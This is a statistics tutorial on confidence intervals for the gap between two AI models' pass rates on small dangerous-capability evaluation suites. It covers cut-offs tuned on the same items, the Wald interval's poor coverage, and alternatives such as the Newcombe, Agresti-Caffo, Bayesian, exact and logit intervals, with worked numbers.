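# Confidence intervals for the gap between two models' pass rates on a small dangerous-capability evaluation, when the pass cut-off was tuned on the same items

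## Pass rates, cut-offs and what the interval is meant to cover

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as turning a known browser flaw into a working attack or working out why a virology experiment failed. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. Readers of the card often want to know whether the new model is more dangerous than the one already in use.

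Evaluators usually compare two models by the gap between their pass rates. On a suite of a few dozen tasks, that gap can change a lot depending on which tasks happened to be included, and a confidence interval shows roughly how much. The interval is harder to get right when the suite is small, and harder still if the evaluators decided what counts as a pass after looking at the results.

### Small suites and their pass rules

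OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four suites on laboratory troubleshooting in biology, with 60, 108, 156 and 322 questions. It also covers ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the same 41 vulnerabilities, a Firefox suite of 50 crash categories, and a DNA-screening suite of 10 pathogens.

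These numbers are small mostly because good items are expensive. For its 156-question suite, OpenAI had PhD scientists write up protocols they had used in their own labs and invent three realistic mistakes for each, which other experts then reviewed. Items also have to stay out of the training data. OpenAI thinks its ExploitBench result may be inflated by what the model saw in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and got in through that one. Running the items also costs money. Anthropic allows up to 300 turns for each ExploitBench attempt and makes five attempts per vulnerability in each of two test conditions.

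The number of questions or trials in a suite can overstate how much information it provides. The 156 questions come from 52 protocols, and three questions about one protocol probably provide less information than three about unrelated protocols. Anthropic's Firefox suite produces 250 trials per model, five from each of 50 starting points, so the relevant sample size for judging how a result would carry over to other tasks is 50.

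Many of these tasks are graded on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. To calculate a pass rate, the evaluator needs a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a pass. On the Firefox suite, attempts score 0 for no progress, 0.5 for control of a processor register and 1.0 for a full working exploit. With the cut-off at 1.0, two older models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, pass 88.4% and 52.4% of trials, a gap of 36 points. With the cut-off at 0.5, their pass rates on the same trials are 90.0% and 87.2%, a gap of 2.8 points.

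Changing the cut-off can also reverse the order of two models. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz suite, which has roughly 830 entry points into open-source software, Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in a smaller share of trials than Mythos 5 (78.7% against 80.0%) but got more top scores (17 against 13).

When a model attempts each item several times, its pass rate also depends on whether we count its average success rate or the share of items it solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security evaluation, includes a suite of 10 long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate on them was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10. One model's average success rate can't be meaningfully compared with the share of items another model solved at least once.

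A decision threshold, unlike a cut-off, is the pass rate or gap at which a developer or regulator acts. In Anthropic's DNA-screening suite, the cut-off for passing a pathogen is a design that meets all five grading criteria. The decision threshold is passing all 10 pathogens with at least one method, which is where Anthropic's lower level of concern begins. Mythos 5.1 passed one pathogen.

The definition of a pass and the threshold are easy to confuse, because changing either can change the verdict. OpenAI's 60-question suite has an indicative threshold of 80%, taken from the experts' consensus answers. Astra scored 63.33%, the equivalent of 38 questions, which is below the threshold. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, and this raises the score to 90%, or 54 questions. Counting refusals changes the definition of a pass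 but leaves the threshold at 80%.

### Forty items, two models

In an invented example, a suite has 40 items. Models A and B each attempt every item once, and a grader gives each attempt a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The team considers five cut-offs.

| Cut-off | A passes | B passes | Gap (points) | A only | B only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 22 | 12.5 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 9 |
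| 6 | 24 | 17 | 17.5 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| 7 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 27 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 34 |

The team reports cut-off 7, where A passes 45% of items and B passes 25%, a gap of 20 points. "A only" and "B only" count the discordant items, those that one model passes and the other fails. At cut-off 7 there are 12, ten for A and two for B. The gap depends only on these 12, because items that both models pass or both fail cancel out. If four of A's ten had gone to B instead, each model would have had six and the gap would have been zero.

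### Coverage

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a study's data by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. The share of repetitions in which it actually does so is the method's coverage. The 95% describes the method rather than any particular interval, which either contains the true gap or misses it, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone.

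Coverage is something one can calculate. Take the simplest case, one model with true pass rate p on n independently drawn items, and write L(x) and U(x) for the ends of the interval that the recipe gives after x passes. Then

coverage(p) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed over every x for which L(x) ≤ p ≤ U(x).

The coverage at p is the total probability of the results whose interval would contain p. With 40 items there are only 41 possible results, so coverage jumps as p changes and results enter or leave the sum. An ordinary method therefore cannot have exactly 95% coverage at every p. It can keep coverage at or above 95% by making the intervals somewhat wider, or it can keep coverage close to 95% and fall short at some values of p. The calculation has the same form for two models tested on the same 40 items, but the possible results are the 12,341 combinations of counts for "A only", "B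 only", "both" and "neither".

With thousands of items the jumps are too small to matter, and much of the advice on AI evaluation was written for that situation. Arawjo (2026) criticizes existing guidance for this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and uses simulations to find methods for suites of fewer than 100 items, preferring those with coverage slightly above the nominal level. That preference seems right for dangerous-capability evaluations, because an interval reported as 95% but with 88% coverage misses the true value 12% of the time instead of 5%. Arawjo's software also reports no statistics for suites of fewer than 15 items, which would exclude both the 10-pathogen suite and the 10-scenario suite.

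### Three gaps an interval could be for

We still need to specify which quantity "the true value" refers to in the definition of coverage. The 40-item example has at least three candidates, and an interval with good coverage for one can have poor coverage for another.

The narrowest quantity the interval could cover is the gap on exactly these 40 items. If each model always gave the same output for the same item, that gap would be 20 points at cut-off 7 and would need no interval. But a model's output usually varies between runs, so each model has some probability of passing each item, and the gap on the suite is the average difference between those probabilities. An interval for this gap has to allow for variation between runs but not for the choice of items, which is fixed.

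Most people want to know how the models perform beyond the 40 tasks in the suite, so they treat the suite as a sample from an item pool, the wider set of similar tasks that could have been in it. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalized the distinction between suite and pool in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

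The same split works for gaps. Let d be the result on one randomly drawn item: +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, 0 otherwise. Its variance has two parts:

Var(d) = variance between items + average variance between runs of the same item.

An interval for the gap across the pool must account for both parts, so it is wider than an interval for the gap on these items, which accounts for only the second. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, on which some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The most common method, which averages over questions and divides the standard deviation by √n, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

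Nobody can separate the two parts in the running example, because each model attempted each item only once. Several attempts per item would make that possible and would also narrow the interval for the pool, but only by shrinking the between-runs part. Shrinking the rest requires more items. Keller and colleagues get narrower intervals by fitting a statistical model of item difficulty and model ability, which requires extra assumptions. It is doubtful that this would help much with 40 items. They tested it on 22 language models and three established benchmarks, and according to Arawjo they note that very small benchmarks limit what any frequentist method can do.

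The idea of a pool has a weakness, because the 41 V8 vulnerabilities were not chosen at random from all such flaws. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, because older flaws might be a poor guide to new ones. An interval for the pool accounts for an unlucky draw but not for drawing from the wrong pool.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy both assume that a correct answer has already been defined. When the cut-off is still to be chosen, the pool has a separate gap for each possible cut-off. Let D(c) be the pool gap at cut-off c, and suppose for illustration that it is 13, 16, 15, 11 and 6 points at cut-offs 5 to 9. The team cannot see these values and has only the observed gaps in the table, which are 12.5, 17.5, 20, 10 and 5 points.

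The team might want the interval to cover the pool gap at the best possible cut-off. If "best" means the cut-off that separates the models most, that is cut-off 6 in the supposed pool, where the gap is 16 points. This target is the same whichever 40 items are drawn. It suits someone asking whether A is well ahead of B at some level of severity.

The team might instead want the gap on new items at the cut-off it actually chose, which is D(7), or 15 points. This gap can never exceed the gap at the best cut-off, and it depends on the data. Another 40 items might have led the team to choose cut-off 8, and the target would then have been 11 points. Measuring coverage therefore means repeating the whole procedure: drawing 40 items, running both models, choosing a cut-off, computing an interval, and checking whether it contains the pool gap at that cut-off. An interval that treats 7 as fixed in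 advance can miss the gap too often under this procedure, even if it has perfect coverage for a fixed cut-off.

For most safety decisions, the interval should cover the gap on new items at the chosen cut-off. An attacker will attempt new tasks, and the developer has published the rule "passes at 7 or above" and will keep using it. If the team had fixed the cut-off at 7 before running anything, the target would be an ordinary difference in generalized accuracy.

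### How a cut-off gets tuned

Tuning means choosing the cut-off after looking at data from the evaluation's own items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, sorts its advice into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Choosing a cut-off belongs to the first stage, but a tuned cut-off is chosen during the third.

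The crudest way to tune a cut-off is to try every value and report the one that sets the models furthest apart. A team can do this without meaning to exaggerate, since a measure on which all models look alike seems useless. Anthropic's card describes a similar case, in which a task on designing RNA sequences gained two new metrics because they "more effectively highlight differences between recent models". Anthropic kept its capability benchmarks on the original metrics and used the new ones only for qualitative insight, which limits the harm. Still, a gap measured on a metric picked for showing gaps is likely to shrink on fresh data.

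A team can also tune the cut-off to human labels. Experts mark which of some attempts would really have helped an attacker, and the team picks the cut-off that agrees with them most often. This ties the cut-off to something outside the comparison, but if the labelled attempts come from the same 40 items, the cut-off is still tuned on the items used to compare the models. Arawjo finds a similar problem in tools that use one language model to grade another. These tools rarely separate the data for aligning the grader with people from the data for validating it.

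Other teams set the cut-off so that a familiar reference model passes a chosen share of the items. This keeps the suite from being so easy that everything passes or so hard that nothing does. If the reference model is one of the two being compared, the team has chosen its pass rate on these items instead of measuring it.

Many cut-offs involve no tuning. In the Firefox suite, a full working exploit means that the model read a secret and copied it to another directory, which would be a sensible definition of success whichever model did better. A score of 7 out of 10 has no such meaning of its own. In the running example, a team might have chosen 7 because it gives the widest of the five gaps, because B passes exactly a quarter of the items at that cut-off, or because expert labels pointed to it. The counts in the table would be the same in each case, but the interval would not need the same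 width, so the team has to say how it chose 7.

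## The Wald interval and its failures in small suites

The simplest interval for a gap is the Wald interval, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that model A attempts nA items and model B attempts nB different items. Write pA for A's true pass rate, and record each attempt as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A single result then has variance pA(1 − pA), and the average of nA independent results has variance pA(1 − pA)/nA. The same goes for B. Because the two samples are separate, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, and its square root is the standard error. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a normal variable lands within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Nobody knows the true pass rates, so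 the last step is to put the observed ones in their place:

gap ± 1.96 × √[pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB]

In the running example at cut-off 7, A passes 18 of 40 items and B passes 10. The sum under the root is 0.45 × 0.55/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40 = 0.0109, so the standard error is 10.4 points and the half-width is 20.4. The interval runs from −0.4 to 40.4 points, so it only just includes zero. (Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n gives −0.7 to 40.7.) If A had passed one more item, the lower end would have been about +2 points, so a small error in the width can change whether the models look different.

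This formula does not account for both models in the example having attempted the same 40 items. It is suitable when an analyst has only the two published pass rates, or when the models attempted different items. Methods for shared items come later.

### The case for normal-theory error bars

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended intervals of this kind to AI developers, most of whom then published scores without error bars and put the highest in bold. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" (another name for the item pool) and computes standard errors from the central limit theorem.

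This approach has several advantages. The theorem applies to any score with finite variance, including partial credit. If two developers each publish a score and a standard error, an outsider can compare their models, even if the developers used different random subsets of the questions. The method also works for questions that come in related groups. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard error about three times as large. An evaluator can also use the same formulas to work out how many questions to commission. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

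Miller does attach the condition that the number of questions be large. With thousands of questions and pass rates away from the extremes, the Wald interval works well. The formula still produces an interval for 40 items, or for 10, but its two approximations, a normal sampling distribution and the use of observed pass rates in the standard error, can both fail at those sizes.

### When almost every attempt fails

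Dangerous-capability suites often produce pass rates near 0% or 100%. Suppose model A passes 3 of 40 items and model B passes none. B's term in the formula is 0 × 1/40 = 0, so the standard error of 4.2 points comes from A alone. The interval runs from −0.7 to 15.7 points.

This is the same interval one would get by assuming that B's true pass rate is zero. The data do not establish that, because a model with a true pass rate of 5% would fail all 40 items 13% of the time. Using 5% in B's variance term would raise the half-width from 8.2 to 10.6 points. The lower end of the interval is also impossible if B's rate is zero, because a gap of −0.7 points would then require A to have a negative pass rate.

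If both models fail everything, both terms are zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that 80 failed attempts are enough to establish that the two pass rates are exactly equal. Suppose the true rates are 2% for A and 0.5% for B, a gap of 1.5 points. All 80 attempts fail with probability 0.98⁴⁰ × 0.995⁴⁰, or 36%, and the interval then misses the gap, so its coverage is at most 64%.

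AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such a result in an attack on a simulated, well-defended company network. Both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth stopped because of an infrastructure problem. The Wald interval for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol runs from 100 to 100 points. GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly better at this task, but the zero width is wrong, because a model that succeeded 80% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 in about 7% of such tests. All the runs also used the same network, so even a correct interval would apply only to that network. Irregular found that neither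 GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, which gives an interval from 0 to 0 however many challenges there were.

In an earlier test, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, finished none of its 10. The Wald interval for the difference is 1.6 to 58.4 points, which excludes zero. But if both models had a true completion rate of 15%, as 3 successes in 20 attempts would suggest, the Wald interval would exclude zero about 8% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. AISI also reported average step counts, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, which use more of the data than the number of finished attempts.

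The zero-width interval is the extreme case of a general fault. The standard error depends on the same few passes as the estimate, so when the pass rate is low, an estimate that is too low also comes with an interval that is too short. For a model with a true pass rate of 5% on 40 items, the correct standard error is 3.4 points. The formula gives that value with two passes, 2.5 points with one, and zero with none. The Wald interval for this model has 86.8% coverage, and nearly all the misses come from runs with no passes.

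Near the ends of the scale, the interval can also include impossible values. If A passes 39 of 40 items and B passes 1, the interval runs from 88.2 to 101.8 points. Cutting it off at 100 removes only impossible values, so it neither harms nor improves coverage.

### Why coverage jumps

Coverage can also fall short for pass rates in the middle of the scale. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that the Wald interval for a single pass rate has 91.9% coverage with 40 items and a true rate of 50%.

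The shortfall arises because the number of passes must be a whole number, which makes coverage jump as the true rate changes. The interval for 14 passes out of 40 ends at 49.8%, and by symmetry the interval for 26 passes starts just above 50%. If the true rate is 50%, both intervals miss it, and these two results occur 4.2% of the time. If the true rate is 49.7%, the interval for 14 passes contains it, and coverage rises to 94.2%.

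Adding items does not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. At a true rate of 50%, Brown and colleagues found 95.1% coverage with 17 items, better than with 40. With 100 items, coverage fell from 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% to 91.1% at 10.7%, and an evaluator cannot know which side of such a drop a model's true rate is on.

Two models tested on 40 items each can produce 1,681 pairs of pass counts, compared with 41 counts for one model, but coverage still jumps as the true pass rates change. Reed (2009), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference between Two Proportions*, plotted coverage for two groups of 20, holding one true rate at 30% and moving the other from 0% to 100%. The curve has a sawtooth shape and lies mostly below 95%.

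### How often coverage falls short

Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, measured how common poor coverage is for the 95% Wald interval. They calculated its coverage for pairs of true pass rates spread evenly over every combination from 0% to 100%.

| Items for each model | Average coverage | Share of settings with coverage below 93% |
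|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 89.1% | 88% |
| 20 and 20 | 92.4% | 40% |
| 30 and 30 | 93.3% | 18% |
| 30 and 10 | 89.5% | 93% |

The last row matters to anyone who runs a new model on a larger suite than they used for the old model. Tripling one model's items while the other stays at 10 barely changes the average, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample.

The running example, with 40 items per model and pass rates of 45% and 25%, is fairly favourable to the Wald interval, whose coverage is probably only a point or two below 95%. Average coverage figures are less reassuring for a suite on which both models do badly, because Agresti and Caffo found that coverage falls towards zero as both true rates approach 0% or 100%.

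Agresti and Caffo attribute the Wald interval's poor coverage to its centring. The interval always has the observed gap exactly in the middle, whereas a better interval is shifted away from extreme results, which tend to be more extreme than the truth. A multiplier larger than 1.96 would lengthen the interval without moving its centre, and in the middle of the scale the interval is not too short. With 10 items per model and one true rate at 50%, it is on average longer than Agresti and Caffo's alternative whenever the other rate is between 11% and 89%. Their alternative adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each model's results, and its coverage is below 93% in only 1% of settings with 10 items per model.

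Another common repair, the continuity correction, adds (1/nA + 1/nB)/2 to each side of the interval, or 2.5 points with 40 items each. This widens the interval and, in Reed's plots, raises coverage above 95%. When both models fail every item, the interval becomes −2.5 to 2.5 points, which is better but still narrow, because a model with a 5% pass rate can easily fail all 40 items. Agresti and Caffo found that coverage with the correction can still drop well below 95% when both rates are near 0% or 100%.

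Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report the most direct test on AI evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem). They simulated suites of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0% to 100%, generated 200 sets of results per rate, and measured the coverage of each kind of interval. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh random numbers. For a single model, the 95% CLT interval covered the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller suites. In a second experiment, they drew two models' pass rates independently and computed the interval for the gap with the two-sample formula above. Coverage was again far below target on small suites.

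The 92.5% figure is an average over all possible pass rates, so it combines the middle of the scale, where the interval does fairly well, with the ends, where it does badly. On a dangerous-capability suite that few models can pass, most pass rates are at the low end.

Bowyer and colleagues also computed intervals for single models on two real benchmarks, a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. On both, some error bars had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. They tried replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a common choice for small samples. This improved coverage for gaps between models, but it made the intervals more than 100 percentage points wide on the smallest suites. It also doesn't help when both models pass no items, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has zero width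 whatever the multiplier. They recommend Bayesian intervals for gaps between two models, calculated by treating every pass rate as equally likely at the start and then updating on the results. They describe Newcombe's interval, covered in the next section, as better than the Wald interval but harder to implement.

### Why the bootstrap does not help

Many evaluation tools compute error bars with the bootstrap, which uses no formula for the standard error. The tool draws 40 results at random from A's 40, putting each one back before the next draw, and does the same for B. It records the gap in pass rates, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of gaps. In the running example this gives roughly 0 to 40 points, almost the same as the Wald interval.

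The bootstrap agrees with the Wald interval because it uses the observed results as a stand-in for the item pool. The variance of a resampled pass rate is therefore p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed pass rate, and the Wald formula uses the same variance.

If B failed all 40 items, every bootstrap resample of its results has a pass rate of zero. For 3 of 40 against 0 of 40, the bootstrap interval is about 0 to 17.5 points, which avoids the impossible values but still leaves out all the uncertainty about B. For 0 against 0, every resampled gap is zero, so the interval has zero width. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because the data don't contain the missing information. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval and found the same poor coverage, along with the same zero-width bars on the mathematics benchmark. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages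 because the central limit theorem already gives the answer, but on small suites neither method fixes the other's problems.

### How many items are enough?

The title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper warns against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". They chose this vague wording to avoid implying that the method always fails below some fixed number and is always sound above it.

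No single number of items makes the Wald interval reliable, because the number needed depends on the pass rate. Agresti and Caffo report how many items a single model needs before the interval's coverage reaches 94% and stays there for every larger suite. That takes 646 items at a true pass rate of 10% and 7,963 at 1%, so a few hundred items are too few at either rate.

These two requirements are much closer in expected passes than in number of items. A model with a 10% pass rate would pass about 65 of 646 items on average, and a model with a 1% pass rate would pass about 80 of 7,963. The second requirement has about twelve times as many items but only about a quarter more expected passes.

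When a model passes one item, the upper end of the Wald interval is about 2.96/n, which corresponds to about 2.96 passes whatever the size of the suite. If the true expected number of passes is slightly above 2.96, the interval misses the true rate whenever the model gets one pass or none, which happens about a fifth of the time. Brown and colleagues found that coverage is 79.2% with 592 items and a true rate of 0.5%. With 40 items and a true rate of 7.4%, coverage is 79.8%. Coverage is no better with nearly fifteen times as many items because the expected number of passes is about three in both cases.

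The same argument applies to failures when nearly everything passes. The relevant count is therefore the smaller of a model's passes and failures, and an interval for a gap needs this count to be large enough for both models. Many textbooks require a minimum of 5 or 10 expected passes, and the same minimum for expected failures. Brown and colleagues showed that this is too lenient. Even in very large suites, the interval's worst-case coverage under this rule is no better than 87.5% with a minimum of 5, and 92.6% with a minimum of 10.

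A team also can't check the expected counts, because they depend on the unknown true pass rate. It could check the observed counts instead, using the Wald interval when it sees enough passes and another method when it doesn't, but the coverage of this combined procedure can differ from that of either method. Always using one method that works at any count is simpler.

In a graded suite, the cut-off determines the number of passes. At cut-off 7, the smallest count in the running example is B's 10 passes. At cut-off 9, A has 5 passes and B has 3, and the Wald half-width shrinks from 20.4 to 13.1 points. Some of that shrinkage is genuine, because low pass rates vary less from sample to sample. But the formula's coverage is least dependable when there are so few passes, so a team that raised its cut-off should not take the narrower interval at face value.

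## Newcombe, score and logit intervals for two separate samples

Statisticians have developed several alternatives to the Wald interval, which leaves out all uncertainty about a model that passes no items. Some compute the standard error at other pass rates the model could plausibly have, and others add a few imaginary results to the data.

In the running example at cut-off 7, A passes 18 of 40 items and B passes 10. Most of these intervals then run from about −1 to 39 points, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters much more when one model passes three items and the other passes none. All the methods here treat the two sets of results as independent, as if each model had attempted a separate set of 40 items.

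### Wilson limits and Newcombe's interval

Newcombe's interval starts from a separate range for each model's pass rate, using a method that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. Take a candidate value p for the true pass rate and check whether the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

The range contains every p that passes this check. An interval built this way, from the values that a test would not reject, is a score interval. Solving for p gives the two Wilson limits, with z = 1.96:

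[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The limits are 30.7% and 60.2% for A, and 14.2% and 40.2% for B. B's range extends 15.2 points above its observed rate of 25% but only 10.8 points below, because a true rate of 40% would produce more variable results than a true rate of 14%. The range for a model that fails all 40 items is 0% to 8.8%. The upper limit is sensible, since a model with a true rate of 8.8% would fail all 40 about 2.5% of the time.

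The obvious next step would be to subtract opposite ends, giving 30.7 − 40.2 = −9.5 points and 60.2 − 14.2 = 46.0 points. This is too wide, because it allows for A being unusually lucky and B being unusually unlucky at the same time. Independent errors combine through their squares, so Newcombe squares the distances from the observed rates to the limits, adds them and takes the root. Writing l and u for a model's lower and upper Wilson limits:

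lower end = gap − √[(p̂A − lA)² + (uB − p̂B)²]

upper end = gap + √[(uA − p̂A)² + (p̂B − lB)²]

In the example, the lower end is 20 − √(14.3² + 15.2²) = −0.9 points, and the upper end is 20 + √(15.2² + 10.8²) = 38.6 points.

The distance from an observed rate to its Wilson limit is exactly 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that limit. Newcombe's interval is therefore the Wald formula with better variances. At the lower end, it uses the variances A and B would have if their true rates were 30.7% and 40.2%, respectively. The two ends use different variances, so the interval need not be symmetric around the observed gap.

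### Adding results, and the Bayesian interval

Agresti and Caffo's method is the easiest to compute by hand. It adds one pass and one failure to each model's results, then applies the Wald formula. In the example, A becomes 19 of 42 and B becomes 11 of 42. The adjusted gap is 19.0 points with a standard error of 10.2, and the interval runs from −1.0 to 39.1. The added results are used only to compute the interval, so the team still reports the observed gap of 20 points.

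The additions pull both pass rates towards 50% and keep the standard error above zero. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, note that some statisticians object on principle to adding invented observations. Like the Wald interval, this one can extend beyond 100 points.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same interval. It assumes that, before the evaluation, every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each model. After 18 passes and 22 failures, A's pass rate has a Beta(19, 23) distribution. After 10 passes and 30 failures, B's has a Beta(11, 31) distribution. A computer draws a pass rate from each distribution, records the difference and repeats this many thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences, about −1.1 to 38.5 points in the example. The means of the two distributions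 are 19/42 and 11/42, the same as the adjusted rates in Agresti and Caffo's method.

If true pass rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this interval's average coverage would be exactly 95%. A simulation that draws the true rates evenly, as Bowyer and colleagues' did for single models, will therefore show good average coverage for it. Coverage at a particular pair of low pass rates can be better or worse. The even spread is also a strange assumption for a suite that few models can pass, because it gives a new model a 50% chance of passing more than half the items. The assumption has the weight of two extra results per model, which is small with 40 items but noticeable with 10.

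Another option, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a pass and half a failure instead of one of each. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015), in *Approximate and Fiducial Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Two Binomial Proportions*, derived the same formula as the Jeffreys interval without Bayesian reasoning and tested it. With 30 and 35 items, its median coverage was 94.7% and its lowest was 89.0% across 10,000 random pairs of true pass rates.

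### Testing each possible gap

Wilson's idea also works directly on the gap, but with a complication. A candidate gap D does not determine the standard error, because many pairs of pass rates have the same gap. Miettinen and Nurminen's interval, published in 1985, resolves this by choosing the pair that fits the data best among all pairs that differ by exactly D. It then measures how far the observed gap is from D:

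T(D) = (p̂A − p̂B − D) / √{[p̃A(1 − p̃A)/nA + p̃B(1 − p̃B)/nB] × N/(N − 1)}

Here p̃A and p̃B are the best-fitting rates that differ by D, and N is the total number of attempts by both models. The interval contains every D for which T(D) lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

For D = 0, the best-fitting common rate is 28/80, or 35%. The standard error is 10.7 points and T is 1.86, so zero is inside the interval. For D = 40 points, the best-fitting rates are about 57.6% and 17.6%, and T is −2.02, so 40 points is outside it. The exact ends, found numerically, are −1.0 and 39.5 points. The factor N/(N − 1) is 80/79 here and widens the interval by less than 1%.

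An interval built this way excludes zero exactly when the matching test finds a significant difference. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide for pharmaceutical statisticians, calls such agreement desirable and in some analyses essential, and notes that not all interval methods provide it. A developer that publishes both a p-value and a Newcombe interval may have to explain why only one of them shows a significant difference.

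### Exact intervals

Miettinen and Nurminen's method still compares T with 1.96, which assumes that T is roughly normal. An exact interval avoids this assumption by calculating the probabilities directly. For each candidate gap D, the computer goes through the pairs of true pass rates that differ by D. For each pair, it adds up the probabilities of all results at least as far from D as the observed one, as measured by a score statistic like T. It keeps D if the largest of these totals is above 5%. Because D is rejected only when the total is 5% or less for every pair, coverage cannot fall below 95%, whatever the true pass rates are.

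This procedure usually gives wider intervals, because it protects against the least favourable pair of pass rates even if the data make that pair implausible. Some versions run two separate tests, one for each end of the interval, and limit each end's error to 2.5%. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, found that inverting a single two-sided test with a total error of 5% is less conservative.

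Fagerland and colleagues compared the intervals using data from a trial of adrenaline doses for children in cardiac arrest. Seven of 34 children on the standard dose were alive after 24 hours, compared with 1 of 34 on the high dose, a gap of 17.6 percentage points. These counts are similar to the pass counts of two models on a hard suite.

| Interval | Lower end (points) | Upper end (points) |
|---|---|---|
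| Wald | 2.9 | 32 |
| Agresti–Caffo | 1.2 | 32 |
| Newcombe | 1.9 | 34 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | 2.8 | 34 |
| Exact, Agresti–Min | 2.4 | 35 |
| Exact, Chan–Zhang | 1.9 | 36 |
| Exact, Santner–Snell | −6.9 | 41 |

The Agresti–Min interval is only about a point wider than Newcombe's. The Santner–Snell interval is about 50% wider than the others and is the only one to include zero, because it ranks results by the raw gap without dividing by a standard error. It was the exact interval that the statistics package SAS offered at the time. A team that uses software to compute an "exact" interval should check which one it computes.

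*Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions* (Peer and Azriel, 2023) uses an optimization program to minimize the total length of exact intervals across all possible results, subject to 95% coverage. With 5 to 10 items per model, the resulting intervals were only about 2.5% to 4% shorter than Agresti and Min's. Most of the extra width of exact intervals evidently comes from the coverage guarantee. The program could not find a solution when both samples had 25 items, so Agresti and Min's method remains the practical choice for suites of 40 items.

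### Three things called a logit interval

The log-odds, or logit, of a pass rate p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so an interval computed on this scale and converted back cannot include a pass rate below 0% or above 100%. People use the scale in three ways to compare two models, and the results measure different things.

Logit limits for each model can replace the Wilson limits in Newcombe's method. A's log-odds are ln(18/22) = −0.20, with a standard error of √(1/18 + 1/22) = 0.32. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to percentages gives limits of 30.5% and 60.4%. The same steps for B give 14.0% and 40.5%. Combining these limits by Newcombe's rule gives an interval for the gap of −1.3 to 38.9 points, slightly wider than the one based on Wilson limits.

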